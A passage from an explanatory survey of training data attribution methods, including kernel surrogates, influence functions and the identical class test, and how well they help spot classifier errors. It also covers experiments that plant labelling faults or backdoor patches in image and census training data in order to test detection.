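Rank agreement between the surrogate and the network ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 across eight combinations of network and dataset. A value of 0.70 means the two put 85% of the pairs in the same order, and 0.88 means 94%. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the value was 0.776, and the surrogate's accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's 93.07%.

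These correlations are high but leave room for disagreement. Engel and colleagues describe a thought experiment with two unrelated classifiers that both nearly always pick the right one of two classes. The classifiers' rank correlation would be about 0.5, only because both separate the classes. Some of the results come from two-class tasks, so zero may be too low a baseline for those results.

For confident errors, it matters more whether the surrogate makes the same mistakes as the network. Engel and colleagues took the inputs that the network or its surrogate got wrong and calculated the share on which both gave the same wrong answer. The share was 75% for ResNet18 and 67% for BERT, a language model they trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. On CIFAR-10, the network and its surrogate each made about 700 errors, which implies that the surrogate reproduced between 78% and 87%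 of the network's errors. For the remaining errors, the contributions add up to an answer that the network didn't give.

The best kernel also depends on which measure is used. For BERT, a kernel based only on the last representation reproduced a larger share of errors (0.91) than the gradient kernel, but its rank correlation was only 0.52, compared with 0.81 for the gradient kernel in the same test.

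Although the surrogate is meant to imitate the network, Engel and colleagues fit it to the original labels rather than to the network's outputs. When they tried fitting it to the outputs of ResNet18, the rank correlation of the gradient kernel fell from 0.776 to 0.44. They suspect that the labels work better because the surrogate then solves the same problem as the network did.

### The bulk of a class and its top examples

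A surrogate assigns a contribution to every training picture, but people usually look at only the top five or ten. Engel and colleagues found that these account for little of the logit. In the pictures they examined, each class's average contribution lay within the middle half of that class's contributions, so the logit came from the bulk of the class rather than from a handful of extreme examples.

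Suppose that the 5,000 dog pictures in the training set contribute 0.002 each on average to the "dog" logit, for a total of 10, and that the top five contribute 0.02 each. Each of those five contributes ten times the average, but together they supply only 1% of the total. Someone who sees only those five pictures may conclude that the network answered "dog" because of them, even though removing them from the sum would only lower the logit from 10 to 9.9. Engel and colleagues therefore think a list of top examples can be misleading unless it comes with the whole distribution of contributions.

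The finding partly reflects the choice of kernel. Engel and colleagues think that dividing by the lengths of the gradients spreads the contributions more evenly, since otherwise a few pictures with very large gradients can dominate. EBE-DNN concentrates the contributions by design, giving all but ten pictures a weight of zero. The number of examples behind a prediction therefore depends on the method as well as the network.

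### Where contributions can contradict the answer

The surrogate's answer is the class with the largest total contribution, so the complete list of contributions always agrees with it. In the four-picture example, adding up all the contributions gives dog at 99.75%, even if the picture shows a cat. A contradiction can appear only in parts of the sum, in a different layer, or where the surrogate differs from the network.

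Cat A's −9 is a contradiction among the individual contributions. Engel and colleagues show a real case, in which both ResNet18 and the surrogate labelled a white inflatable boat "frog" when its true class was ship. The training cats made the highest contribution of any class, in the cat logit, but pictures from the other classes subtracted so much from that logit that the frog logit was higher.

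A training example's contribution to a single logit can change even when the model's confidence doesn't. Suppose the weights of cat A were 0 for dog and +20 for cat, instead of −10 and +10. The dog logit would be 12 and the cat logit 6. The lead would still be 6, and the confidence would not change for this picture or any other, but cat A would no longer contribute anything to the dog logit. Contributions to the difference between the two logits avoid this problem. Cat A contributes −18 under either set of weights, and its contribution remains the largest in size.

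The parts can also differ because of numbers that the output layer ignores, like the third number in the earlier toy network. Such a number adds amounts to the individual representer contributions. These amounts cancel exactly in the total, but they may still affect how the examples rank.

Another layer can give a different result because the sum doesn't constrain that layer. In Dong and colleagues' automobile example, the neighbours at layer 15 included pictures from several classes, although those at layer 14 supported the right answer. A mismatch like this may come from the choice of layer rather than from an error.

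Finally, the surrogate's prediction may differ from the network's. ResNet18 correctly classified a photograph of a horse standing with its handler in front of a trailer, with truck as a close second. The surrogate predicted truck, so its contributions added up to truck, and a person who took them as an explanation of the network's prediction would have wrongly suspected an error.

### The examples that would change the answer

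A picture's contribution to a score is a different quantity from the effect of removing the picture and retraining. Deleting cat A from the four-picture sum raised the dog logit to 12, but only because the other weights stayed fixed. Retraining without cat A would change those weights. If the training set contained a near-copy of cat A, the copy would make up for most of cat A's contribution, and the logit might barely change.

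The direct way to measure that effect is to remove one example, retrain the model, and compare the predictions. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out, doing this for all $n$ examples means training the model $n$ times. Gogulapati used 45,000 pictures, so this would take 45,000 training runs.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an estimate from statistics that avoids the retraining. Let $\hat\theta$ be the trained model's adjustable numbers, which minimise the average training loss $R(\theta)$. Now give one training example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. At the new minimum, the gradient of the total must again be zero:

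$$\nabla R(\theta) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta) = 0$$

For a small $\epsilon$ the minimum moves only slightly, by an amount $\Delta$, and the gradient of $R$ changes by about $H\Delta$. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives of $R$, which describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Since $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ was zero to begin with,

$$\Delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

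The effect on the loss of a new example $z_{\text{test}}$, per unit of added weight, follows from the chain rule:

$$\mathcal I(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Removing the training example is the same as setting $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the loss should change by about $-\mathcal I/n$. The example was helpful if removing it raises the loss and harmful if removing it lowers the loss.

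The Hessian $H$ of a network with 11 million adjustable numbers would have about 121 trillion entries, making it far too large to invert. Koh and Liang instead find the product of $H^{-1}$ and the new example's gradient by successive approximation, without writing out $H$. They do this once for each new example and then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

Whether a training example counts as helpful depends on which label the loss uses. For the cat that the model classified as a dog, helpful examples are those that push the model toward "cat" if the loss uses the true label, or toward "dog" if it uses the predicted label. Only the predicted label is available once the model is in use. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the predicted label, so removing an example with a positive score should lower the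 model's confidence in its answer, and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

With two classes, switching the new example's label reverses the ranking of training examples and changes the scale of their scores. When a model predicts "dog" with 99.75% confidence, the new example's gradient is about 400 times smaller with the label "dog" than with the label "cat", because the loss for "dog" is already close to zero. Scores for confident predictions can therefore be so small that rounding errors change the ranking.

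Koh and Liang checked the estimate by retraining. They chose a handwritten digit that a simple linear classifier had misclassified, removed the 500 most influential training digits one at a time, and found that the predicted and measured changes matched closely. For a small convolutional network, the correlation over 100 removals was 0.86. Larger networks are a harder case because their training rarely ends at the minimum that the derivation assumes.

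Influence can differ greatly from similarity. Like representer weights, it is larger for training examples that the model fits poorly, but it also depends on the other training examples through $H^{-1}$. An example has more influence if it changes the model in a direction in which the rest of the training data hardly vary, because the other examples then do little to counter the change. When Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell ones from sevens, some training sevens made the model less likely to recognise another seven. In a test with photographs of dogs and fish, some of the training photographs that most helped the model classify a fish correctly were of dogs.

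A few training examples can also have far more influence on a prediction than the rest. Koh and Liang used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to train a model to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. Only 3 of the 24 children under ten had been readmitted, and the researchers removed 20 of the other 21, leaving three readmitted children and one who wasn't. The resulting model misclassified many children in the test set. For one randomly chosen error, each of the four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient. This doesn't conflict with Engel and colleagues' finding about the bulk of a class, since it concerns the effect of removing examples from a linear model's training data when a group has almost no examples.

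### How many removals turn an answer around

Removing one training example often has too little effect to change the predicted class. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, therefore looked for the smallest set of examples whose removal would change it. Their method estimates how much each removal would change the predicted probability, sorts the examples by that estimate, and adds up the changes until the total crosses the decision threshold. A second version repeats the search within the set it finds to make that set smaller. They tested the method on five binary text classification tasks, using only logistic regression, a linear model for which influence estimates work well.

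For movie reviews represented by their word counts, the method found a set for 78% of the test reviews, and retraining confirmed essentially all of these sets. They contained 151 reviews on average. For graded essays, the method found a set for only about one in ten. More confident predictions generally took more removals to change, but some changed after only a few.

The model misclassified one favourable review as negative, and removing a single unfavourable training review reversed the answer. The two reviews had little in common apart from words such as "sex" and "drugs". The training example therefore gives a reason to doubt the prediction, but a check for mismatched classes would miss it because its label agrees with the predicted class.

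Adding up individual estimates ignores how examples replace or reinforce one another. The datamodels method learns the effects from many training runs on different subsets of the data. This takes more computation but can account for more of these interactions. *Datamodels* (2022) reports that predicted and actual effects remained highly correlated in retraining tests that removed up to a fifth of the training set. Removing examples with a predicted effect of zero made almost no difference.

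Some researchers also use the term "kernel surrogate" for this type of model. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the surrogate predicts how the test loss depends on the choice of training data, whereas Engel and colleagues' surrogate predicts the class of a picture after training on all the data.

### How far the methods agree

A similarity search takes less compute than gradient-based methods, but it may not be a good substitute because the two can pick out different training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. Some used gradients, including influence functions, and others used the model's internal representations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. The gradient rankings had almost no correlation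 with the text-embedding rankings.

They also tried an easier test, using one method's scores to predict which of two training documents another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same source of information. When the sources differed, accuracy exceeded 65% only for word overlap paired with text embeddings.

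*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes AirRep, which trains its representations so that a training example's similarity to an input more closely reflects its influence on the prediction. An ordinary network isn't trained this way, so the examples nearest to an input may not be the ones that shaped the network's answer.

Schoenegger and Roth studied text generation and warn that simpler classification tasks may give different results. Yeh and colleagues found more favourable results when they compared methods on one CIFAR-10 picture. Influence functions and representer points both identified training pictures of dogs as helpful and those of horses as harmful, while plain distance between pictures did not reflect the classes.

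## What it means when the examples come from the wrong class

A training example can come from the "wrong" class because its class differs from either the predicted class or the true class. If a classifier labels a picture of a cat as a dog, training pictures of cats are wrong in the first sense and training pictures of dogs are wrong in the second. The two senses are the same when the prediction is right. Users don't know the true class, so they can check the examples only against the prediction.

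### The five combinations

The predicted, true and attributed classes can all be the same or all be different, or exactly one of them can differ from the other two. That makes five combinations. In this table the classifier always predicts "dog":

| Predicted | True | Attributed | What an observer sees | What the observer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Dog | Dog | Agreement | The answer is right |
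| Dog | Cat | Dog | Agreement | The answer is wrong, and the examples make it look right |
| Dog | Dog | Cat | Disagreement | The answer is right, so the alarm is false |
| Dog | Cat | Cat | Disagreement | The answer is wrong, and the examples show the right class |
| Dog | Cat | Deer | Disagreement | The answer is wrong, and the examples suggest another wrong class |

An error is hardest for an observer to spot when the classifier confidently labels a cat as a dog and the training examples are dogs too. The same network produces both the confidence and the examples, so they are not separate reasons to trust the answer, though they may seem to be. If the network represents an unusual cat like a dog, its confidence will be high and the examples will match.

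When the examples disagree with the answer, replacing the answer with the attributed class helps only if that class is the true one. Engel and colleagues' network classified an inflatable boat as a frog, but training images of cats contributed most, so the replacement would have been "cat", which is also wrong. With only two classes, an attributed class that differs from a wrong answer must be the true class.

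### How much a disagreement raises the chance of error

As a hypothetical example, suppose a system accepts 1,000 confident predictions and 20 are wrong. The training examples come from a different class than the predicted one for 12 of the 20 wrong predictions and 49 of the 980 right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples disagree | 12 | 49 | 61 | 20% |
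| Examples agree | 8 | 931 | 939 | 0.9% |
| All predictions | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

A prediction is far more likely to be wrong when the examples come from a different class than the one predicted. This happens with 60% of wrong predictions but only 5% of right ones. Right predictions are so much more common, however, that they still make up four in five of the cases where the classes differ.

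Bayes' rule shows how the rarity of errors and the quality of the alarm combine:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{disagree})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{disagree})} = \frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{right})}\times\frac{P(\text{disagree}\mid\text{wrong})}{P(\text{disagree}\mid\text{right})} = \frac{20}{980}\times\frac{0.60}{0.05} = \frac{12}{49}$$

A disagreement multiplies the odds of an error by 12, whatever those odds were before. If the two rates stayed the same and 100 of the 1,000 predictions were wrong, 57% of the alarms would be real, compared with about 2% if only 2 predictions were wrong. High-confidence errors are rare among confident predictions in any reasonably good classifier, so alarms about them tend to be mostly false. But the two rates might change, because a very confident prediction probably has fewer similar examples from other classes. That would reduce false alarms but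 could also cause more errors to be missed.

AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. With agreement as the score, a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one in 57% of pairs and ties with it in 41%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.775 whether 57% of the alarms are real or only 2%.

Whether a 20% chance of error justifies a review depends on how much work the review takes and how much harm an error would do. For medical scans, it could easily be worth checking 61 predictions to find 12 errors. Automatically replacing the answer with the attributed class would be a bad idea either way, because it would make 49 right answers wrong and correct at most 12 wrong ones, lowering accuracy from 98% to 94.3% at best.

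### Examples that support the wrong answer

In the invented numbers, the examples match the wrong prediction in 8 of the 20 errors. With some methods the share is much higher. Engel and colleagues' surrogate gave the same wrong answer as ResNet18 on at least 78% of the network's errors. If the attributed class is the one with the largest total contribution, it will match the network's wrong answer on all of those errors. A surrogate that imitates the network more closely can expose fewer errors this way.

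Some of these errors are easy to understand from the pictures. The network classified a small boat resting on grass as a plane, and the training planes made a strong contribution that the other classes did little to offset. It classified a car on a raised platform as a bird, and some of the most similar training birds were large, with round black bodies and thin legs. It also classified a person sitting on the nose of a plane as a horse, and many of the most similar training pictures showed people riding horses.

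Comparing the class labels of these examples would not flag the plane or the bird. A person who looked at the examples might notice that only the pose or outline matched, but they could also see that the new picture shows a car.

For the boat on grass, the total contributions supported "plane", but the most similar training pictures were mixed. The attributed class therefore depends on how one ranks the examples, as it did for the four-picture classifier. These cases come from a small selection of pictures, so they don't show how common such errors are.

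### Tracing an error to part of a training picture

A training photograph may contain several objects, so its label doesn't always show what the network learned from it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address this with a heat map over the training picture instead of the new one. They first score each training picture $z$ by comparing two gradients:

$$S(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}}),\ \nabla_\theta L(z)\bigr)$$

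If the loss gradients for $z$ and the new picture point in similar directions, another training step on $z$ should lower the loss on the new picture, so $z$ counts as helpful. If they point in opposite directions, $z$ counts as harmful. Bacha and George then calculate how much a slight change to each pixel of the training picture would change $S$. They average the result over about 50 noisy copies of the picture to get a smoother map.

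They applied this to a ResNet-18 that had called a sheep a dog. Of the two most harmful training pictures, one showed a dalmatian that looked rather like the sheep. The other contained both a dog and a sheep, but the heat map highlighted the dog.

The loss on the sheep picture uses its true label, so this method explains errors that someone has already found. If the loss used the predicted label instead, the dalmatian would probably count as helpful, and the examples would support the model's answer.

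To test whether the maps find the pixels that matter, Bacha and George trained a small network on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. For each of 50 test pictures, they chose the 20 most helpful pictures from the remaining 10%. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each chosen picture, replaced the rest with the dataset's average, and trained the network for one more step on the result. They then measured how the loss on the test picture changed and repeated the procedure with randomly chosen pixels.

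Keeping the highest-scoring 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. This advantage shrank as the share of pixels kept grew, and at 70% it was no longer statistically clear. The complete images lowered the loss by 0.218, more than any selection did, so the pixels left out were also useful to the network.

The test shows that the maps do better than chance at finding useful pixels. It is weaker evidence about the sheep, because it used helpful pictures instead of harmful ones, and a different network and dataset. It also measured the effect of one extra training step on new pictures. Showing that the dalmatian caused the error would require retraining the network without the dalmatian. The reported uncertainty may be too small, since each test picture appears in 20 of the 1,000 comparisons.

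In another experiment, Bacha and George knew the cause of the errors in advance because they had planted it. They added a red square to the corner of the training pictures of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often mistook sheep without one for cows. For one of these errors, an ordinary heat map over the test picture highlighted the sheep, because the map couldn't highlight a square that wasn't in the picture. The most influential training pictures were sheep with red squares, and the heat map over the most influential one highlighted the square.

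The model predicted cow here, while the true and attributed classes were both sheep. That disagreement shows the prediction was wrong, but only the square explains why. Finding the disagreement also required the true label, because Bacha and George's score uses it.

A patch can also produce examples whose label matches the wrong prediction. In a three-class version of the test, some of the training pictures of dogs had a patch, and so did test pictures of ships. As the share of patched dogs grew, the network classified more of the patched ships as dogs. The maps of the most harmful training pictures also concentrated more on the patch.

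### Wrong labels and poisoned pictures

Examples can also support a wrong answer because their own labels are wrong. Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, created such a case with census records and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model is an ensemble of decision trees. Each tree runs a record through a series of tests to an endpoint, called a leaf, which holds a number. The model adds the numbers from all the trees and predicts a high income if the total is positive.

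Decision trees have no gradients to compare, so TREX measures how similar two records are by the leaves they share. It sums the squares of the numbers at those leaves. It then fits a kernel surrogate to the model's predictions, which gives each training record a weight.

The original training data contained 395 people under 18, all with a low-income label. Brophy and Lowd kept 98 records of 17-year-olds and changed 83 of the labels to high income. As expected, the model began to predict high incomes for 17-year-olds in the test set. For one of these errors, 97 of the 98 records formed a cluster of very similar examples that contributed heavily to the wrong answer.

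A check for mismatched classes would find nothing unusual, since most of those records had the same label as the wrong prediction, "high income." But the records are still useful, because anyone who read them would find dozens of 17-year-olds who supposedly earned more than $50,000, and might well suspect the labels.

This was a favourable test because the researchers planted the fault themselves, changing 85% of the labels in a small, easily recognised group. They analysed a single error and didn't report the model's confidence in it. If the wrong labels had been scattered across the data, correctly labelled people of the same age would probably have outweighed them, and the errors would have been harder to trace.

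Brophy and Lowd did test scattered errors in a different way, by randomly changing 40% of the training labels in each of four datasets. They then checked and corrected records in order of the size of their TREX weights. At every stage, this gave higher test accuracy than the other orders they tried. Several of the other orders, including one based on how often a record was among another's nearest neighbours, often did worse than checking records at random. TREX weights can therefore help find bad labels before anyone has noticed a wrong prediction.

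In data poisoning, an attacker adds a patch like the red square to some training pictures and gives them all the same false label, so that the trained network will give that label to any picture with the patch. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training pictures and changed their labels to "deer". The trained network then classified nearly every test picture with a yellow square as a deer.

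The researchers tried to trace these errors by finding the five training pictures most similar to each test picture. If at least three of the five were poisoned, they flagged the test picture as poisoned. They ran this on the 10,000 ordinary test pictures and on copies of them with yellow squares. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned pictures that were flagged.

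| What the similarity compares | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 99.99% | 100.00% |
| Gradients compressed by random projection | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Representations from several layers | 99.71% | 100.00% |
| Last representation only | 1.65% | 50.61% |

The figures in the bottom row can't both be right. A recall of 50.61% means 5,061 correctly flagged pictures, and a precision of 1.65% would then require more than 300,000 flagged pictures, but the test had only 20,000. The two numbers may have been swapped. Still, other evidence suggests that the last representation did badly. A surrogate that used only this representation was 81 percentage points less accurate than the network on the poisoned pictures, while the one that used uncompressed gradients almost exactly matched the network's accuracy.

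This probably happens because long training makes the last representations of all pictures in a predicted class nearly the same. Engel and colleagues expect this effect in general but didn't test whether it explains this failure. A car with a yellow square would then be about as close to ordinary deer as to the poisoned pictures. A search of the last representations could return five real deer, while a gradient search would return five pictures with yellow squares.

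In both searches the labels would be "deer", so comparing classes would not reveal the attack. The filter worked because the researchers knew which training pictures they had poisoned. A real defender wouldn't know this, but might notice that the examples for a supposed deer showed cars and birds with the same yellow square.

### Examples that are about something else

Training examples can also be barely related to the new input, whatever their class. This matters for language models, which can state their confidence in words or numbers. A model might state 90% confidence because it learned relevant facts, or because it learned how people usually express certainty. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to distinguish these two causes with a method called TracVC.

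The researchers asked a model a factual question, then asked for the probability that its answer was correct. For each question, they searched the model's training data for ten texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability and the number the model gave. They scored each text's influence by the cosine similarity between the loss gradient for that text and the loss gradient for the whole exchange, including the stated probability.

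Xia and colleagues call a model's stated confidence content-grounded if the texts about the question and answer have more influence on it than the texts about confidence. To measure this, they compare every text in one group with every text in the other, which makes 100 pairs per question, and add up the results over all the questions:

$$\text{content groundness} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the text about the content has more influence}}{\text{pairs in which the text about confidence has more influence}}$$

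A value above 1 means that texts about the content win more often. The researchers needed models with public training data, so they used three OLMo models and a version of Llama 3.1, along with earlier training stages of these models, for a total of 11. The questions came from five collections and numbered 4,817. The main results for the finished OLMo models combine texts from their initial training and their later fine-tuning:

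| Model | Content groundness | Pairs won by texts about the content |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |

The percentages follow from the ratios if ties are negligible. When OLMo-7B was asked about the genre of "Foxy Brown", some of the most influential texts were unrelated to the question but contained the word "confidence". Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified. They also suggest that larger models may be more sensitive to superficial patterns, but they tested only one model of the larger size, and the differences in the table are moderate.

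It is also unclear how much the ratio reveals about the stated probability. When the researchers left the probability out of the exchange, the ratios changed by no more than 0.03. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but the score may mostly reflect the question, the answer and the wording of the request, which stayed the same. A text about confidence may also be a legitimate influence, since the model has to learn from some text how to answer a request for a probability.

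Content groundness can help find errors only if it differs between right and wrong answers. It was clearly higher for right answers in OLMo2-13B, but the smaller OLMo models did not show the same pattern. Across the question collections, its correlation with accuracy was moderate and not statistically significant.

Xia and colleagues intend the ratio for large sets of answers, because influence estimates for individual texts can be too noisy to judge a single answer. Even for large sets, the result depends on how the influence scores are summarized. In OLMo2-13B, the single most influential text was usually about confidence, but the ten texts about the content had a higher average influence. The search also misses relevant texts that use different words, and some texts may belong in both groups. The researchers did not compare their influence scores with those of other methods.

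A text or picture about a different subject can still be relevant. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, found examples in models that answer questions about images. Their method, MOSAIC, divides each training example's influence among features that the model's representations share. Each feature responds to particular words and parts of an image, which shows what in the training example had an effect.

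One of their models correctly answered a question about an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. Some of the most influential training examples also asked about an enlarged heart, but others asked about fluid around the lungs and other findings. For a question about oedema, or fluid in the lungs, the most influential example asked about a different finding, consolidation, but its written report described congested blood vessels in the lungs, which is closely related to oedema. A check that compared only the names of the findings would have marked the examples about other findings as mismatched.

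Yao and colleagues also compared one right and one wrong answer to questions about everyday photographs. For the right answer, the influential training examples and features matched the relevant parts of the image. For the wrong one, they matched something prominent in the image that fitted the mistaken answer, so the examples again supported the error.

The features in these explanations seem to affect the models' answers. When Yao and colleagues removed the 256 most influential features from one model, 38.3% of its answers to questions about photographs changed. Removing the 256 most active features instead changed only 8.3%. They did not retrain the models without the influential examples, so it is less certain that those examples caused the answers.

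The comparison of the two answers is only an illustration, so it doesn't show how often wrong answers have this kind of support. A person who didn't know the correct answers would have seen examples that fitted the model's answer both times.

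## When the attribution method is at fault

When the top training examples come from a different class than the predicted one, the classifier may have made an error, or the attribution method may have picked poor examples. Some methods pick examples from other classes so often that a mismatch is hardly any evidence of a classifier error. Other methods are just as useless for finding errors because they almost never produce a mismatch.

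### The identical class test

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) proposed the identical class test, which requires the training example that a method ranks first to belong to the class the model predicted. An explanation that fails the test amounts to "this is a cat because it resembles this dog", and they worry that people who see such explanations will ignore a model even when it is right. They treat the test as a minimum, so a method that passes may still give poor explanations.

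They ran the test on 13 combinations of model and data, using linear classifiers and neural networks on two datasets each of images, texts and tables. For each combination, they trained the model ten times, drew 500 test inputs each time, and counted how often the top example had the predicted class.

| What the method compares | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Fisher kernel | 0.23 |
| Influence function | 0.37 |
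| Last representations, by dot product | 0.58 |
| Raw inputs, by distance | 0.62 |
| Loss gradients, by dot product | 0.70 |
| Last representations, by cosine | 0.89 |
| Loss gradients, by cosine | 0.996 |

The Fisher kernel is similar to the influence function, but it replaces the Hessian with a matrix that measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are to its parameters. The averages don't all cover the same models, because a linear classifier has no hidden-layer representation to compare.

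Comparing the raw inputs did better than influence functions, even though it ignores the model. On CIFAR-10, influence functions succeeded for 10% of the inputs with a small neural network and 9% with a linear classifier. With ten classes, picking training pictures at random would do about as well. Anyone who treated a mismatch as a warning would have been warned about nine in ten predictions.

### A few examples that outrank all the others

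The three gradient methods with low scores all favor training examples with long vectors. Each method can be written as a dot product between a vector for the new input and a vector for the training example, so the vectors' lengths matter as well as their directions. The new input's vector is the same in every comparison, so the ranking depends only on the length of the training example's vector times the cosine between the two vectors. A training example with length 50 and cosine 0.1 scores 5, while one with length 2 and cosine 0.9 scores only 1.8, although it points in nearly the same direction as the new input. A long enough vector can rank first even when its cosine is only slightly positive, so the same example can come first for inputs of many different classes.

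Hanawa and colleagues found this in their small CIFAR-10 network. Influence functions, the Fisher kernel and the gradient dot product selected only the very few training pictures that had extremely long vectors.

Training examples with large gradients, like those with large representer weights, tend to be ones the network fits badly. After long training, the network fits nearly all its training pictures well, and the few it still fits badly dominate the rankings.

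Replacing the dot product with a cosine removes the effect of vector length. This raised the success rate of the Fisher kernel from 0.20 to 0.93 on the small CIFAR-10 network, and the success rate of influence functions from 0.09 to 0.82 on handwritten digits. But influence functions improved only from 0.10 to 0.12 on the CIFAR-10 network, so length can't be the whole reason they failed there.

### Why the gradient cosine nearly always passes

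The gradient cosine has a further advantage in this test, because the predicted class is part of its calculation. For a new picture, the loss uses the model's own answer as the label. Let $p$ be the list of class probabilities for a picture and $e_y$ a list with 1 for the label $y$ and 0 elsewhere. The difference $r = p - e_y$ is called the residual. For the output layer, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class $k$ is $r_k h$, where $h$ is the representation. Summing over the classes gives the dot product for two pictures, and dividing by the lengths gives the cosine:

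$$g\cdot g' = \sum_k r_k r'_k\,(h\cdot h') = (r\cdot r')(h\cdot h')$$

$$\cos(g,g') = \cos(r,r')\,\cos(h,h')$$

Hanawa and colleagues derive this for a linear classifier, where $h$ is the input. A residual is zero or negative for the label's class and zero or positive for every other class. If two pictures have the same label, their residuals have matching signs everywhere, so $\cos(r,r')$ can't be negative. If the labels differ, the residuals have opposite signs for both labels' classes, and the cosine is often negative.

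In the earlier example, a classifier calls a new picture of a cat a dog, with probabilities of 0.992 for dog, 0.007 for cat and 0.001 for ship. With "dog" as its label, the picture's residual is (−0.008, 0.007, 0.001). A training cat with probabilities of 0.08, 0.90 and 0.02 has the residual (0.08, −0.10, 0.02), and the cosine between the two residuals is about −0.95. For a training dog with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the cosine is almost 1. If the new picture's representation has a cosine of 0.95 with the training cat's and 0.40 with the training dog's, the gradient cosines are about −0.91 for the cat and 0.40 for the dog. The training cat resembles the new picture more than the dog does, but it ends up near the bottom of the list because its label contradicts the prediction.

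With two classes, the residual cosine is always 1 or −1. If the representations also contain no negative numbers, which is common after a ReLU, no example from the other class can outrank one from the predicted class. With more classes there are exceptions, mainly when the model gives both pictures some probability of belonging to the same third class. The derivation covers only the output layer, but Hanawa and colleagues measured the same pattern for the full gradients of their small CIFAR-10 network.

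They recommend the gradient cosine for explanations, but their results suggest that it is a poor way to catch errors, although they don't draw this conclusion themselves. The top example it selects nearly always belongs to the predicted class, so it can rarely show that the prediction is wrong. Their linear classifier for CIFAR-10 was right only 35% of the time, yet the top example had the predicted class in practically every case, including almost all of the wrong answers. The small neural network was wrong on 28% of the pictures, but the top example's class differed from the prediction on only about 1% of all pictures. Even if the prediction was wrong in every one of those cases, they would expose only about one error in 28.

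A perfect error detector would pass the identical class test exactly when the model is right, so its success rate would equal the model's accuracy. The small network's accuracy is 0.72, and the cosine of the last representations had a success rate of 0.78. Its mismatches could be useful warnings, but we can't tell from the success rate whether they occurred on the model's errors.

### Agreement with the class is not fidelity to the network

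Engel and colleagues argue that checking the class of the examples is not enough, because an attribution method should reflect how the network behaves. A method that picked a random training picture from the predicted class would always pass the identical class test, even though it would use nothing from the network except its prediction. They therefore compare their surrogate's probabilities and errors with the network's instead.

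Hanawa and colleagues also merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a model to tell the two apart, and checked whether each method's top example came from the same original class as the input. If cats and frogs both belong to class A, the label A doesn't help a method choose a cat for a cat, so the random picker would do badly here. The gradient cosine still came first, but its average success rate was only 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the cosine of the last representations and 0.31 for influence functions. The residuals alone did no better than chance, so the rest of the gradient carries information about the picture.

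K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, reject the identical class test for a different reason. A model that learns to recognise words containing the letter "a" needs words without it just as much, so the most influential example for a prediction may well come from the other class. Koh and Liang's fish classifier, for example, learned partly from photographs of dogs. A low score on the test is therefore a serious fault in a method meant to find similar examples, but not necessarily in one meant to estimate the effect of removing an example. Still, the examples that influence functions picked on CIFAR-10 came from almost random classes, which is hard to explain as useful contrast.

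### Class outliers

The examples that dominate the rankings may be unusual images. In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) studied high-loss training examples, which they call class outliers. These often look partly like another class and can be hard even for a person to label.

The researchers trained a model to distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of fish and compared four attribution methods: influence functions, datamodels, TracIn and relative influence. TracIn adds up gradient dot products over several snapshots of the model saved during training. Relative influence penalises examples that affect the whole model, which in practice removes those with a high loss.

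Three of their measures show whether a method gives each input its own explanation:

- Relevance is the average similarity between an input and the examples listed for it.
- Popularity is the chance that a given training example appears in the list for a random input.
- Overlap is the number of examples that two inputs' lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list.

For the first three methods, a few examples appeared in far more lists than the rest, and the most frequent ones usually had a high loss. With ten examples per list, influence functions had a relevance of 0.52 and an overlap of 0.16, so the lists for two random photographs shared roughly two or three examples. Relative influence did better on both, with a relevance of 0.68 and an overlap of 0.06.

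(A further measure, the share of the training set that a method ever uses, is hard to interpret. The reported values fall as the lists get longer, but a longer list can only add examples.)

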